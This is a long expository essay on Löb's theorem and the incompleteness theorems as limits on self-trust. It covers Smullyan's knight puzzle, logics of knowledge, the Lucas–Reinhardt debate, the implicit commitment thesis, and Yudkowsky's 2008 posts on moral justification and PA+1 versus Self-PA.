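In a 1986 paper and a 1987 book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided*, the American logician Raymond Smullyan restated the incompleteness theorems as facts about people and their beliefs. His version of Löb's theorem takes place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor with rheumatism has come to try the local cure. Her doctor has told her that if she believes the cure will work, it will, and she trusts him. A native tells her: "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work." She reasons as follows:

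1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said.
2. I will also notice that I believe he is a knight.
3. From these two beliefs I will conclude that the cure will work.
4. If I believe that the cure will work, it will. The doctor said so.
5. So if I ever believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
6. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

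This is the proof of Löb's theorem, with "he is a knight" as the self-referential sentence L. In general, a reasoner who believes "if I believe p, then p" will come to believe p if four conditions hold: she draws the logical consequences of her beliefs; whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it; she believes that she has both of these habits; and there is some sentence q that she believes is equivalent to "if I believe q, then p".

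The visitor's new belief is harmless because believing in the cure makes it work, but believing a moral claim doesn't usually make it true. Suppose she has no view on whether eating meat is wrong but trusts her conscience, so she believes "if I believe that eating meat is wrong, then it is wrong". If she meets the four conditions, she will conclude that eating meat is wrong without considering any facts about animals. If she also believes "if I believe that eating meat is not wrong, then it is not wrong", she will conclude that eating meat is not wrong, and her beliefs will be inconsistent.

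Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she believes "if I believe p, then p" only when she already believes p, and conceited if she believes it for every p. A consistent reasoner who meets the four conditions for every p has to be modest.

Real people do not meet all these conditions, but the argument does not need them in full. For example, nobody draws every consequence of their beliefs, but most adults could follow the six steps of the visitor's argument. Cross tried to prove a result like Thomason's without assuming that believers draw every consequence. His abstract now includes a notice of technical mistakes in four lemmas and one theorem, with corrections published separately.

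People also have beliefs they have never noticed. Someone may find out only from his own behaviour, for example, that he distrusts his brother. This makes the second condition false in general, but that does not help much here, because the visitor reaches her belief by explicit reasoning and would almost certainly notice it.

The third condition is harder to meet. In lines 1 to 3, the visitor predicts how she would reason if she came to believe that the native is a knight. A real person might get distracted or lose interest. If she thinks she would draw the conclusion only nine times out of ten, she can't assert line 5 outright, and she can't complete the argument.

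The native's statement can serve as the sentence q, and so can the English sentence "if I believe this sentence, then eating meat is wrong". But a real visitor has no compelling reason to believe that every native is a knight or a knave, and she could more sensibly give up that belief than take his word about the cure. Likewise, someone may doubt that the English sentence is either true or false. Such doubts don't arise in arithmetic, because the fixed-point lemma guarantees that q exists and that the equivalence is provable.

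Few people are conceited in Smullyan's sense either. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in his book but writes in the preface that it surely contains some errors. Most of us have a similar attitude to our moral views. We think that what we believe after reflection is probably true, but the argument above requires more than "probably" (a later section treats probabilistic self-trust). People can also change their minds, whereas the theorems of a fixed theory stay theorems. If the visitor notices that she has condemned eating meat on no evidence except her trust in her conscience, she can withdraw some of that trust.

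### Knowledge and belief as operators

Most logicians who study knowledge avoid the paradox by treating "knows that" as an operator. A predicate attaches to the name of a sentence, as in K⌜φ⌝, while an operator attaches to the sentence itself, as in Kφ, much as "not" does. We can interpret Kφ with diagrams of worlds and arrows like those for GL. Here the arrows from a world lead to all the worlds the person cannot rule out. No world in a GL diagram has an arrow to itself, but every world in a diagram for knowledge does, because someone who knows only truths cannot rule out the actual world. Kφ therefore implies φ, and we can consistently add that the person knows this.

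No contradiction follows, because the language has no fixed-point lemma. K needs an actual sentence after it, and no finite sentence can contain itself, so the language cannot express g.

Treating belief as an operator avoids the contradiction, but it also prevents us from stating some general claims. Jerzak's example is "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too". A standard operator cannot express this, because "knows" applies here to a variable and not a sentence. It also cannot express "whatever I believe about right and wrong is true", except one case at a time, so we cannot state the universal claim that we wanted to investigate.

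The contradiction returns if we add self-reference in another way. For example, if we introduce a sentence letter g with the axiom g ↔ ¬Kg, Montague's five-line derivation works as before. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that switching to operators is not enough to escape the paradox, and *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) finds that the apparent advantages of modal treatments disappear once the language allows self-reference.

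### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach (2024) starts from this problem in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. He thinks a logic for human-like reasoners has to allow self-referential sentences, because people understand them. He asks which of the usual operator logics avoid Löb's theorem once such sentences are allowed. Proving the theorem for an operator requires a self-referential sentence like L and counterparts of the three derivability conditions: the agent believes every theorem of the logic, draws conclusions by modus ponens, and, whenever she believes something, believes that she believes it (positive introspection).

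The standard logic of belief (KD45) has all three, and it also has the axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent. She believes this axiom, so by Löb's theorem she also believes a contradiction, and the logic is inconsistent. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, fail more directly. For every statement φ, the agent knows that if she knows φ, then φ is true, so by Löb's theorem she knows φ.

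Ahrenbach solves this by dropping introspection. His agent may believe something without believing that she believes it, and may lack knowledge without knowing that she lacks it. As before, what she knows is true, she believes whatever she knows, her beliefs are consistent, and she draws all the logical consequences. He adds the principle that if she believes φ, she doesn't believe that she fails to know φ. He rejects a stronger principle, that she believes she knows everything she believes, because it would bring positive introspection back. A weaker version of his logic requires only that if she believes φ, she doesn't know that she fails to know it.

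These logics block the derivation of Löb's theorem but not of Montague's, because knowledge still implies truth and the agent still knows every theorem. If we allow the knower sentence g, with g ↔ ¬Kg, the five-line proof works without introspection. Ahrenbach uses diagrams of worlds to prove his logics sound, but no diagram in which each world has an arrow to itself can make g equivalent to ¬Kg at every world. His proof therefore covers only languages without the knower sentence, although he objected to the standard logics because they cannot handle such sentences. To admit it, he would have to weaken his account of knowledge further, perhaps by denying that the agent knows every theorem.

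His principles for belief alone do better. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard showed in 1987 that we can consistently add to arithmetic a predicate that applies to every theorem, is closed under modus ponens, and never applies to both a sentence and its negation. They were studying truth, but the result also covers a believer who lacks introspection and correctly believes that her beliefs are consistent.

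Suppose such a believer also believes "for every x, φ(x)" whenever she believes φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. A result that Vann McGee published in 1985 implies that the theory describing her is then ω-inconsistent. This means that, for some property, the theory proves for each number separately that it has the property, but also proves that some number lacks it.

### Whether a mind can know its own consistency

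In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from his incompleteness theorems that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems that no human could ever solve. Suppose that some machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that humans could ever prove, and that these are all true. Then the machine never lists 0 = 1. By the second incompleteness theorem, it also never lists the sentence stating that it never lists 0 = 1. That sentence is true, but no human could ever prove it.

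The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind surpasses every machine. He claimed that for any machine supposed to model his mind, he could see that its Gödel sentence is true, while the machine could not prove it. But the Gödel sentence is true only if the machine is consistent, so Lucas has to know that it is. If the machine really does model his mind, this means knowing that his own reasoning is consistent. He held that we can assert this informally, and in a later paper he called it "an act of faith".

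Hutton (2003), in *This Gödel is killing me*, first published in 1976, objects that nobody is in a position to know this. He imagines a mind that picks its beliefs at random from a list of propositions and their negations. With two propositions there are 15 possible sets of beliefs, and 7 contain a proposition together with its negation. With more than 16 propositions, over 99 percent do. He concedes that real people do not pick their beliefs at random, so these figures are a poor guide to anyone's actual chances of holding contradictory beliefs. But real contradictions are harder to spot, because they usually emerge only after we work out what our beliefs imply.

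Hutton's main argument is that if I know that I am consistent, the probability that I am consistent is 1, and then no evidence can ever count against it. A rational person could not hold such a belief, he concludes, so I do not know that I am consistent. This standard for knowledge is too strict. I can know where I parked my car even though a report of thefts in the street would make me less sure. The argument works against someone who claims to be certain of his own consistency, but it is much weaker against someone who has good, fallible reasons for believing in it.

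Hutton also asks what would stop another philosopher from claiming the same certainty for a philosophy of life or a set of religious axioms. If an act of faith can establish that arithmetic is consistent, it is hard to see why it could not also establish any moral code.

Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas in 1967 that the theorems leave open whether I am a machine. He argued that they show at most that if I am one, I cannot prove, of the program I actually run, both that it is mine and that everything it proves is true.

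William Reinhardt made this precise in the 1980s, in an arithmetic with an added operator for knowledge. Suppose I know that machine number e lists exactly the sentences I know. "Machine e lists sentence x" is a formula of arithmetic, so the fixed-point lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "machine e never lists this sentence". Since I also know that everything I know is true, Montague's five-line argument gives a contradiction. If I know only that some machine lists what I know, I have no particular number to put into the formula, so I can't construct the sentence the argument needs. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine can consistently know that it is a machine as long as it does not know which one, and Timothy Carlson proved this in a paper published in 2000.

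In 2014 Samuel Alexander showed another way to restore consistency. He constructed a machine that knows its own code but does not know that everything it knows is true. An idealized reasoner can therefore know its own rules completely or trust its conclusions in general, but under Reinhardt's assumptions it cannot do both. If moral reasoning is part of such a system, a perfectly logical person who knew the complete rules by which she reaches all her conclusions, including moral ones, could not also know that these rules lead only to truths.

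Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, defends the possibility that the mind is equivalent to a machine that does not know its own consistency. Gödel mentioned this possibility but did not count it as a genuine third option. Barcsák argues that, if the mind is such a machine, we must commit ourselves to the consistency of human reasoning without proof, and that this commitment is best described as ethical. We do have to rely on our reasoning before we can prove anything about it. But Barcsák also holds that the commitment is inevitable for anyone who uses formal systems to gain knowledge, and it is odd to call a commitment ethical if nobody who reasons this way could avoid making it.

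### Putnam on standards of justification

Lucas and his critics were arguing about mathematical proof. In "Reflexive Reflections" (1985), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the discussion to everything we can be justified in believing. He argued that if a complete formal description of our standards of justification were correct, those standards could not justify us in accepting it.

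We can state the argument using a sentence J equivalent to "D does not count J as justified". Suppose we are justified in accepting both that D describes our standards correctly and that these standards never justify a contradiction.

1. If D counted J as justified, we would be justified in believing J, and so in believing that D does not count J as justified.
2. We could also check that D does count J as justified, and we would be justified in believing that.
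3. Our standards would then justify a contradiction, so D does not count J as justified.
4. This is what J states, so we have just justified J, and a complete description of our standards has to count it as justified.

This is Cook's argument about belief with "justified" in place of "believed". It shows at most that we could not be justified in accepting the right formal description of our standards as both correct and complete. Like the arguments of Benacerraf and Reinhardt, it does not rule out that such a description exists.

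In a 2008 book about Putnam's use of Gödel, Jeff Buechner objected that the theorems limit only what we can establish with mathematical certainty. We accept most descriptions of people on weaker evidence. A psychologist could have strong experimental support for D without having proved it. Line 4 is much less convincing if each premise is only very probable. Justified beliefs also need not satisfy all the conditions in the argument. Makinson's author may be justified in believing each statement in his book and also in believing that one of them is false, so his standards seem to justify beliefs that cannot all be true.

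Putnam's argument also depends on D being a complete description. A description of part of our standards, such as the rules for judging whether a promise is binding, need not cover the reasoning in lines 1 to 4. We could then justify the claim that these rules never approve a broken promise using standards outside the description, just as a stronger theory can prove PA consistent.

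## 1991 to the present: whether accepting a theory commits one to its consistency

Suppose a mathematician accepts every axiom of PA and someone asks her whether PA proves 0 = 1. She will say that it doesn't, and it would be odd for her to say she has no opinion. But PA does not prove Con(PA), so her answer does not follow from the axioms she accepts, which raises the question of where it comes from.

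Someone who accepts PA might have learned that it is consistent from set theory or from Gentzen's proof. But people who have never heard of Gentzen are just as confident that PA is consistent, and confidence in set theory's consistency needs explaining too. Many philosophers have therefore tried to explain this confidence by examining what it means to accept PA.

### Feferman's thesis

Solomon Feferman gave a well-known statement of this idea in "Reflecting on Incompleteness" (1991). He wrote that Gödel's theorems point to "larger and larger systems whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory" (quoted in Nicolai and Piazza, 2019, *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*). Each larger system adds a reflection principle for the one before.

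Feferman also described how the mathematician could get to the first of these principles, if she has the word "true":

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of PA is true.
4. 0 = 1 is not true, so it is not a theorem.

PA cannot define "true", so Feferman added it as a new predicate with its own axioms, and avoided the liar paradox by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. Step 3 also needs additional induction axioms, because it uses induction on a formula that contains the new predicate, and PA's induction axioms cover only formulas of arithmetic. Much of the later dispute is about whether someone who accepts PA has to accept these additional induction axioms.

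### Dean's objection

In 2014 the philosopher Walter Dean named Feferman's idea the implicit commitment thesis. In his version, anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is also committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not imply. Dean objected that some people have coherent reasons for accepting a theory without this further commitment. He called such a theory epistemically stable and gave two examples.

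The first is a finitist of the kind William Tait described, who accepts primitive recursive arithmetic. She thinks of numbers as finite sequences and accepts only functions that she can build up by repeating simple steps. She does not accept induction for every formula of arithmetic, but uniform reflection would force her to. Let φ(x) be any formula. For each number m, we can prove

if φ(0), and φ(x + 1) whenever φ(x), then φ(m)

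by using modus ponens m times. Elementary arithmetic, a weak theory that the finitist accepts, can prove that such a proof exists for every m. Uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic then gives us the same statement with "for every m" in front, which is the induction axiom for φ. A commitment to uniform reflection would therefore be a commitment to all of PA.

Nicolai and Piazza add a more extreme case, the mathematician Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every number n. The proofs above use only logic, so uniform reflection for logic alone is enough. This principle says that all numerical instances of what pure logic proves are true. Nicolai and Piazza show that adding it to an arithmetic weak enough for Nelson yields all of PA, which proves that 2ⁿ always exists, so Nelson could not consistently accept even this principle.

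Dean's second example comes from the philosopher Daniel Isaacson, who accepts PA and holds that it already contains every purely arithmetical truth. By "purely arithmetical" he means truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers. To see that PA's Gödel sentence is true, we also have to understand it as a statement about proofs in PA and see that PA is consistent. A "first-orderist" who follows Isaacson can believe Con(PA), but she needs some ground for it besides her grasp of that structure.

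PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀. This is a difficulty for Isaacson's view because such induction looks like a claim about infinite objects. Dopico (2024) defends Isaacson by arguing that PA's proofs of these claims use only finite mathematics, and that the ordinals are finitary objects even though they are infinite.

### Accepting a theory under a description

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) answers that accepting a theory can commit a person to claims about it only if she first grasps the theory under some description of its axioms. Tait's finitist accepts each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic when she meets it. But she has no general concept of a function, so she cannot formulate the claim that all these axioms are correct. On Brauer's version of the thesis, she is therefore not committed to reflection.

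The same is true of many people's moral views. Someone may agree with every verdict a moral theory implies without ever having formulated the theory. If a philosopher then shows her its axioms, she may not know whether they are consistent, and her uncertainty would not conflict with anything she believes.

Brauer concedes more to the first-orderist. He imagines a very intelligent animal that grasps PA's axioms and reasons with them but has no general concept of a proof. The animal is not committed to Con(PA), so Brauer limits the thesis to creatures that have the concept of a proof. The first-orderist could accept the limited thesis, because she claims only that Con(PA) does not follow from our grasp of the numbers alone. She can still hold that anyone who also understands proofs should believe it.

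Brauer's positive argument is about mathematical certainty, which he defines as having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose I am certain of a theory's axioms under a description I understand. It is also certain that if the axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds. Whatever follows from certainties is itself certain, so I can be certain that if φ is provable, then φ. This conclusion is local reflection, and the argument reaches it without using a theory of truth.

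Brauer's example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt is Robinson arithmetic. The example is safe but yields little, since PA already proves the reflection sentences for Robinson arithmetic. If PA is also certain, the argument gives us Con(PA), and we can then repeat it for PA with Con(PA) added. Brauer infers that, for any ordinary list of axioms, we can never be certain that the list implies all and only the sentences we can be certain of. If we could, the list's consistency would be certain but would not follow from the list.

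The argument does not extend to theories that we merely have good reasons to believe, because good reasons for some axioms are not always good reasons for whatever follows from them. Before Russell found his paradox, Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons for his axioms about sets. Those axioms turned out to be inconsistent, so they imply that 0 = 1, which nobody has good reasons to believe. Very few people could claim mathematical certainty about a moral theory, so Brauer's argument gives most of us no assurance about ours.

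### A fixed core and a variable part

Nicolai and Piazza accept Dean's examples but keep a version of the thesis. They divide commitment into two parts. The first, the "semantic core", is shared by everyone who accepts the theory. It consists of the usual principles about truth (for example, "not-A" is true exactly when A is not true) and the statement that all the theory's axioms are true. The second part depends on a person's reasons for accepting the theory.

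Someone who accepts only PA and its core can take steps 1 and 2 of Feferman's argument. She can also go through any particular proof line by line and conclude that its last line is true. But she cannot take step 3, which covers all proofs at once, because the core does not allow "true" in the induction axioms. Graham Leigh proved that adding the core to a theory like PA yields no new theorems in the theory's own language, so the first-orderist can accept the core without going beyond PA. Feferman does allow "true" in the induction axioms, and he gets every reflection principle for PA.

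It is less clear that the first-orderist can stop there. Nicolai and Piazza argue that induction for "true" is a mathematical assumption, not part of the word's meaning. They cite Hartry Field's remark that induction rests on the fact that each natural number has only finitely many predecessors. But this fact supports induction for any property. If some theorem of PA were false, there would be a shortest proof of a false theorem, because only finitely many lengths are shorter than any given one. Isaacson bases PA on our grasp of the structure of the numbers, so a follower of his who understands "true" has no obvious reason to exclude it from induction.

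### Two principles that imply reflection

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai took a different approach in 2022. They did not ask why anyone has these commitments but looked for principles that any account of commitment should satisfy. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, restate the two they chose:

- **Invariance.** If a weak arithmetic proves that every proof in T can be efficiently converted into a proof of the same sentence in T′, then whatever T commits us to, T′ does too.
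- **Reflection.** If a weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then T commits us to "for every x, φ(x)".

The second principle looks much weaker than a reflection principle for T, because it is about axioms and not about everything T can prove. For example, if a moral code numbers all promises and has a separate axiom against breaking each one, then anyone who accepts the code is committed to the claim that breaking any promise is wrong. But together the two principles imply uniform reflection for any T that contains a little arithmetic:

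1. For all numbers n and m, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m)". If n does code such a proof, T proves φ(m), and the conditional follows. If it does not, T can check this by calculation.
2. Let T′ be T with all these conditionals added as axioms. T already proves each of them, so by invariance T′ commits us to nothing that T does not.
3. By the second principle, T′ commits us to "for all n and m, if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m)".
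4. This is uniform reflection for φ, so T commits us to it as well.

Neither principle does this alone. Invariance holds even if a theory commits us only to its own theorems. The second principle by itself also gives nothing beyond what T proves, if T contains elementary arithmetic and its axioms are given by a scheme, as PA's are.

Dean's first-orderist has to reject one of the principles, and invariance is the natural choice. She accepts PA's axioms because they describe the numbers. The axioms added in step 2 are also theorems of PA, but we need a general fact about proofs to know that all of them hold. If commitments depend on a person's reasons, T and T′ can differ in what they commit her to, even though they prove the same sentences. The derivation shows which assumption Dean has to deny, but it does not refute him.

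In their 2023 paper, Łełyk and Nicolai also iterate the process and extend it to languages other than that of arithmetic. Applying it to a moral theory would require that extension.

### Believability

We can owe someone money without having any, and likewise a commitment to Con(PA) is not yet a reason to believe it. The Polish philosopher Cezary Cieśliński looked for the reason in a theory of what is believable, which he published in 2017. He adds a predicate "x is believable" to a theory T, with these assumptions:

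- Everything T proves is believable.
- Whatever follows by modus ponens from believable sentences is believable.
- If the enlarged theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is believable.
- If the enlarged theory proves that φ(x) is believable for every x, it also proves that "for every x, φ(x)" is believable.

Let φ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". We saw earlier that T proves, of every x, that φ(x) is provable in T. So φ(x) is believable for every x. By the last assumption, the sentence "for every x, φ(x)", which is Con(T), is therefore believable too.

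The theory has no rule for inferring φ from "φ is believable", so this derivation does not prove Con(T). The believer has to take that step herself, and according to Cieśliński, she should be ready to accept a sentence if she has shown that it is believable and has no independent reason to reject it. The derivation also works when T is inconsistent, but a contradiction in T, once found, would give her an independent reason to reject Con(T).

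*Reflecting on believability* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) studies what can be derived in this way, compares the approach with its rivals, and concludes that the formal results favour Cieśliński's theory. These results are unlikely to persuade a finitist, though, because the last of the four assumptions takes us from all the instances to the universal sentence, and she refuses to take that step for arbitrary formulas.

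### Entitlement without proof

Another possibility is that we can be warranted in believing Con(PA) without evidence for it. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that reflecting on a theory we accept can give us a belief in its consistency that is warranted but not justified. He relies on Crispin Wright's notion of entitlement, which Wright had developed to answer sceptics about perception.

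When I read a thermometer, I take for granted that it works. I could test it against another thermometer, but then I would be taking the second one for granted. On Wright's account, I am entitled to rely on an assumption of my inquiry if I have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. The consistency of PA fits this description well. Mathematicians who use PA rely on its consistency and have no reason to doubt it, and any proof of it has to use something PA does not prove.

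In another 2021 paper, Martin Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai applied this idea to an imaginary mathematician called Hypatia. They argued that she can extend her mathematical knowledge with a simple concept of truth, on which asserting a sentence is always equivalent to asserting that it is true. She is entitled to trust the resulting theory, but because of the liar sentence she has to give up classical logic for sentences about truth.

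One might reply that Hypatia does not need entitlement, because Feferman's four steps already justify her belief. *Soundness arguments and transmission* (Zicchetti 2023) relates the question of whether they do to a debate about perception. Conservatives think I can learn by looking that the wall is red only if I already have some justification for thinking the lighting is normal. Liberals think it is enough that I have no reason to suspect the lighting. If liberals are right, the four steps can give someone her first justification for believing that PA is consistent. They can't if conservatives are right, because she needed that justification before she could rely on the axioms. This conservative objection is similar to Poincaré's complaint against Hilbert.

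Entitlement is easier to get than justification, but Brauer notes that it is also weaker and more controversial. Even a person who sincerely accepts a monstrous moral theory, and has noticed no contradiction in it, seems as entitled as anyone else to assume that it is consistent.

### A theory that states what it cannot prove

All these replies appeal to a belief that a person holds in addition to her theory. Bruno Whittle asked whether the theory could include that belief. Suppose we want a theory S that contains everything we accept about a subject, and the subject includes what S can prove. We accept that S does not prove 0 = 1, so S ought to prove that it does not.

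Whittle (2016), in *Proving Unprovability*, describes a general way to extend any theory T that we accept to such a theory. We add a new predicate, "provable", which is to mean "provable in S". It applies directly to sentences and not to their Gödel numbers. We also add two rules:

- From A, infer "A is provable".
- From not-A, infer "A is not provable".

He took the idea from Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Kripke suggested that we can learn the word "true" by learning that we may call a sentence true whenever we may assert it, and untrue whenever we may deny it.

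T refutes 0 = 1, so by the second rule S proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in S. To prove consistency in general, Whittle adds an axiom that whatever follows logically from provable sentences is provable. If A and not-A were both provable, 0 = 1 would be provable too, so S proves that no sentence is provable together with its negation. Whittle also shows that if T is true under its intended interpretation, then everything S proves is true when "provable" is read as "provable in S".

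The standard proof of Gödel's theorem fails for S because the derivability condition D3 does not hold. Whenever S proves A, it also proves "A is provable", but it does not prove, for every A, "if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable". Whittle grants that we would like to have this principle. But we would also like S to prove "if A is provable, then A" for every A, and we have learned to do without that because of Löb's theorem.

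If a sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable, S neither proves nor refutes it, and cannot prove that it is unprovable. Whittle describes another extension that can prove that such a sentence is unprovable, but it gives up some classical inferences. Let c be a name for the sentence "c is not provable". The extension proves that "c is not provable" is not provable, and it proves that c is this sentence. But it does not allow the obvious inference that c is not provable, because that would amount to proving c. A third version keeps all three derivability conditions, but its language cannot express sentences like c.

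Gödel's theorem still applies to S, so S does not prove Con(S), the arithmetical sentence that expresses S's consistency using Gödel numbers. S does prove a sentence with the same meaning in the new vocabulary, but it does not prove that the two sentences are equivalent.

For a moral theory, this is the assurance we wanted at the beginning. If T has the axiom "no massacre is permissible", it refutes "some massacre is permissible", so S proves that the refuted sentence is not provable in S. But the second rule is safe only if S is consistent, so someone who doubts S's consistency has no reason to trust the result.

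### What a person may believe about her own theory

Suppose a woman accepts a theory T that consists of PA and some moral axioms. The views differ on what she may believe about T and on what justifies her in believing it.

| View | What she may believe | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Feferman | Everything T proves is true, and the same for each theory she reaches by adding this | Her acceptance of T, with induction for "true" |
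| Dean | Possibly nothing beyond T's theorems | Her own reasons for accepting T, which may not reach further |
| Brauer | If T proves φ, then φ, for each φ | Her certainty about T's axioms, if she has it |
| Nicolai and Piazza | T's axioms are true; whether all its theorems are true depends on her standpoint | Her understanding of truth and her reasons for accepting T |
| Łełyk and Nicolai | Uniform reflection for T | Two general principles about commitment |
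| Cieśliński | T is consistent, unless she has a reason to think otherwise | A proof that Con(T) is believable |
| Horsten | T is consistent | Entitlement, without evidence |
| Whittle | An extension of T is consistent, and proves this in its own vocabulary | Her acceptance of T, and rules that are safe if T is true |

None of these grounds is a reason to accept the moral axioms in the first place. If she has good reason to believe that lying is wrong, she may also have some right to trust what follows from that belief.

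## 2008: Löb's theorem brought to moral justification

Someone who believes that lying is wrong can give reasons for that belief, and reasons for those reasons, but eventually she reaches standards that she cannot derive from anything else. In the summer of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about how she can defend those standards. He put *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* in the middle of the series because he thought logic could clear up a confusion between doing what is right, doing what humans do and doing whatever one likes, which his explanations had repeatedly failed to resolve.

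### Arguments and the minds that hear them

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008), Yudkowsky claimed that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, some possible mind would not accept it. He was addressing the hope for a moral argument that nobody could reject. Some people expected any sufficiently advanced machine to discover such an argument and act on it.

Yudkowsky points out that a trillion bits can describe about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to fail. This is weak support, because "every multiple of four is even" covers infinitely many cases and has no exceptions. His description of how to build a mind that disagrees is more convincing. Suppose a mind accepts some argument, and a transistor inside it puts out +3 volts as it does so. We could build a near copy with one extra part, which Yudkowsky pictures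 as a little grey man under a trapdoor, that switches this transistor to −3 volts at that moment. The copy goes through the same argument and rejects it.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky criticized people who settle the matter by definition, as one would by refusing to call the copy a mind. A better reply counts only minds that can look after themselves. A mind that reasons "I don't want to die, this poison would kill me, so I should drink it" would soon die, and perhaps all minds that survive accept some simple logic and arithmetic. It is harder to see why they would all have to care about anyone else's life.

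The construction works for every argument, including the three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2, so it can't show that morality is mere opinion without showing the same of arithmetic. Some readers nevertheless cited it against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) replied that Yudkowsky had meant his claim to cover mathematics and science as well. The claim doesn't depend on Gödel's or Löb's theorems, since we can support it just by describing how to build the mind that disagrees.

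### The Tortoise's notebook

An older puzzle explains why adding premises to an argument cannot force anyone to accept it. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue of 1895, begins with a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both match a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides match each other.

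The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles asks him to accept that statement too, and they write it down as C. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but he still doesn't accept Z, because he hasn't granted "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles adds that statement as D. Months later he is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached step 1,001.

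Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody responded to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew immediate replies. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic. The usual lesson is that an argument needs rules as well as premises, and that following a rule is different from accepting one more sentence.

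Yudkowsky drew the same lesson about minds in *Created Already In Motion*. To get from X and "if X then Y" to Y, a mind needs a process that actually adds Y to its beliefs. A rock has no such process, so it would never reach Y however many premises we wrote on it. Action also needs a process. Suppose a mind believes that there is a toddler on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", a word Yudkowsky made up. It won't act on these beliefs unless it has a mechanism that carries out whatever it labels fuzzle. Believing that it is fuzzle to carry out such plans won't supply that mechanism.

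A reader named Ari objected that the Tortoise could now demand a second process to make the mind run the first, and so on. Yudkowsky answered that the process is an action rather than a statement. The Tortoise can withhold assent only from statements, so his regress cannot start.

Anyone who already follows the rule gains nothing from the lines that Achilles adds, such as C, because she could reach Z without them. But someone who accepts PA gains new theorems, such as Con(PA), by adding the reflection principles that logicians use.

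Another reader complained that having to start somewhere does not mean that one has started in the right place.

### Judging standards by themselves

Yudkowsky took up this worry in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (July 2008). One of his examples is an urn from which we have drawn 3 red balls and 6 white ones. If we assume the urn's maker chose the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If we assume the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls, 7 of the 11 left are red, so the probability is 7/11. Both answers obey the laws of probability and use the same evidence.

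Some starting assumptions are much worse. Yudkowsky imagines beings who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, and when we ask why they stick with this assumption, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own standard is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time.

We are in a similar position, since we expect the future to resemble the past partly because that expectation has served us well. Yudkowsky's answer is to keep questioning the assumption with our best reasoning, even though that reasoning depends on it. We can ask how often our brains get things right and where they came from. Natural selection would quickly have removed animals that expected the opposite of what they had experienced. These inquiries use the standards under examination, but he thinks we have nothing else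 to use. He points out that people who lose their religion do so by noticing, while they still believe, that nobody answers their prayers, not by first emptying their minds.

He contrasts this with a sheet of paper bearing two statements, that the whole sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet's support for itself would be just as strong if it gave the mass as 30 grams. We can plausibly explain how evolution could produce brains that learn from experience, but not how the correct mass could have got onto the paper.

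Yudkowsky gives no precise test for telling a harmless loop from a vicious circle and leaves the distinction to common sense. His account of evolution relies on evidence about the past, so it would not persuade the beings who reason backwards and can reassure only people who already reason roughly as we do.

### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

*You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (19 August 2008) connects this with Löb's theorem through a puzzle. Nobody has found a false theorem of PA, and its logic leads only from truths to truths, so it should be safe to add the scheme "what is provable is true". Yet Löb's theorem seems to imply that everything would then be provable.

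The solution is that "provable" could mean two things here, provable in PA or provable in the new system. Yudkowsky calls the resulting systems PA+1 and Self-PA, and compares them with pocket calculators:

| System | What it adds to PA | Status | What the matching calculator displays for 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Nothing | Sound, as far as anyone knows | The sum, 5 |
| PA+1 | Whatever PA proves is true | Sound if PA is sound, and stronger than PA | Whatever the PA calculator displays, so 5 |
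| Self-PA | Whatever Self-PA proves is true | Inconsistent | Whatever it itself displays, which could be anything |

PA+1 is PA with local reflection, the first step in Turing's sequence of theories. Self-PA is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If the calculator in the last row displays 54, the 54 correctly describes the display but gives no information about 2 + 3. The comparison is a little loose, since this calculator could display any one number, while Self-PA proves every sentence, including that 2 + 3 is 5 and that it is not.

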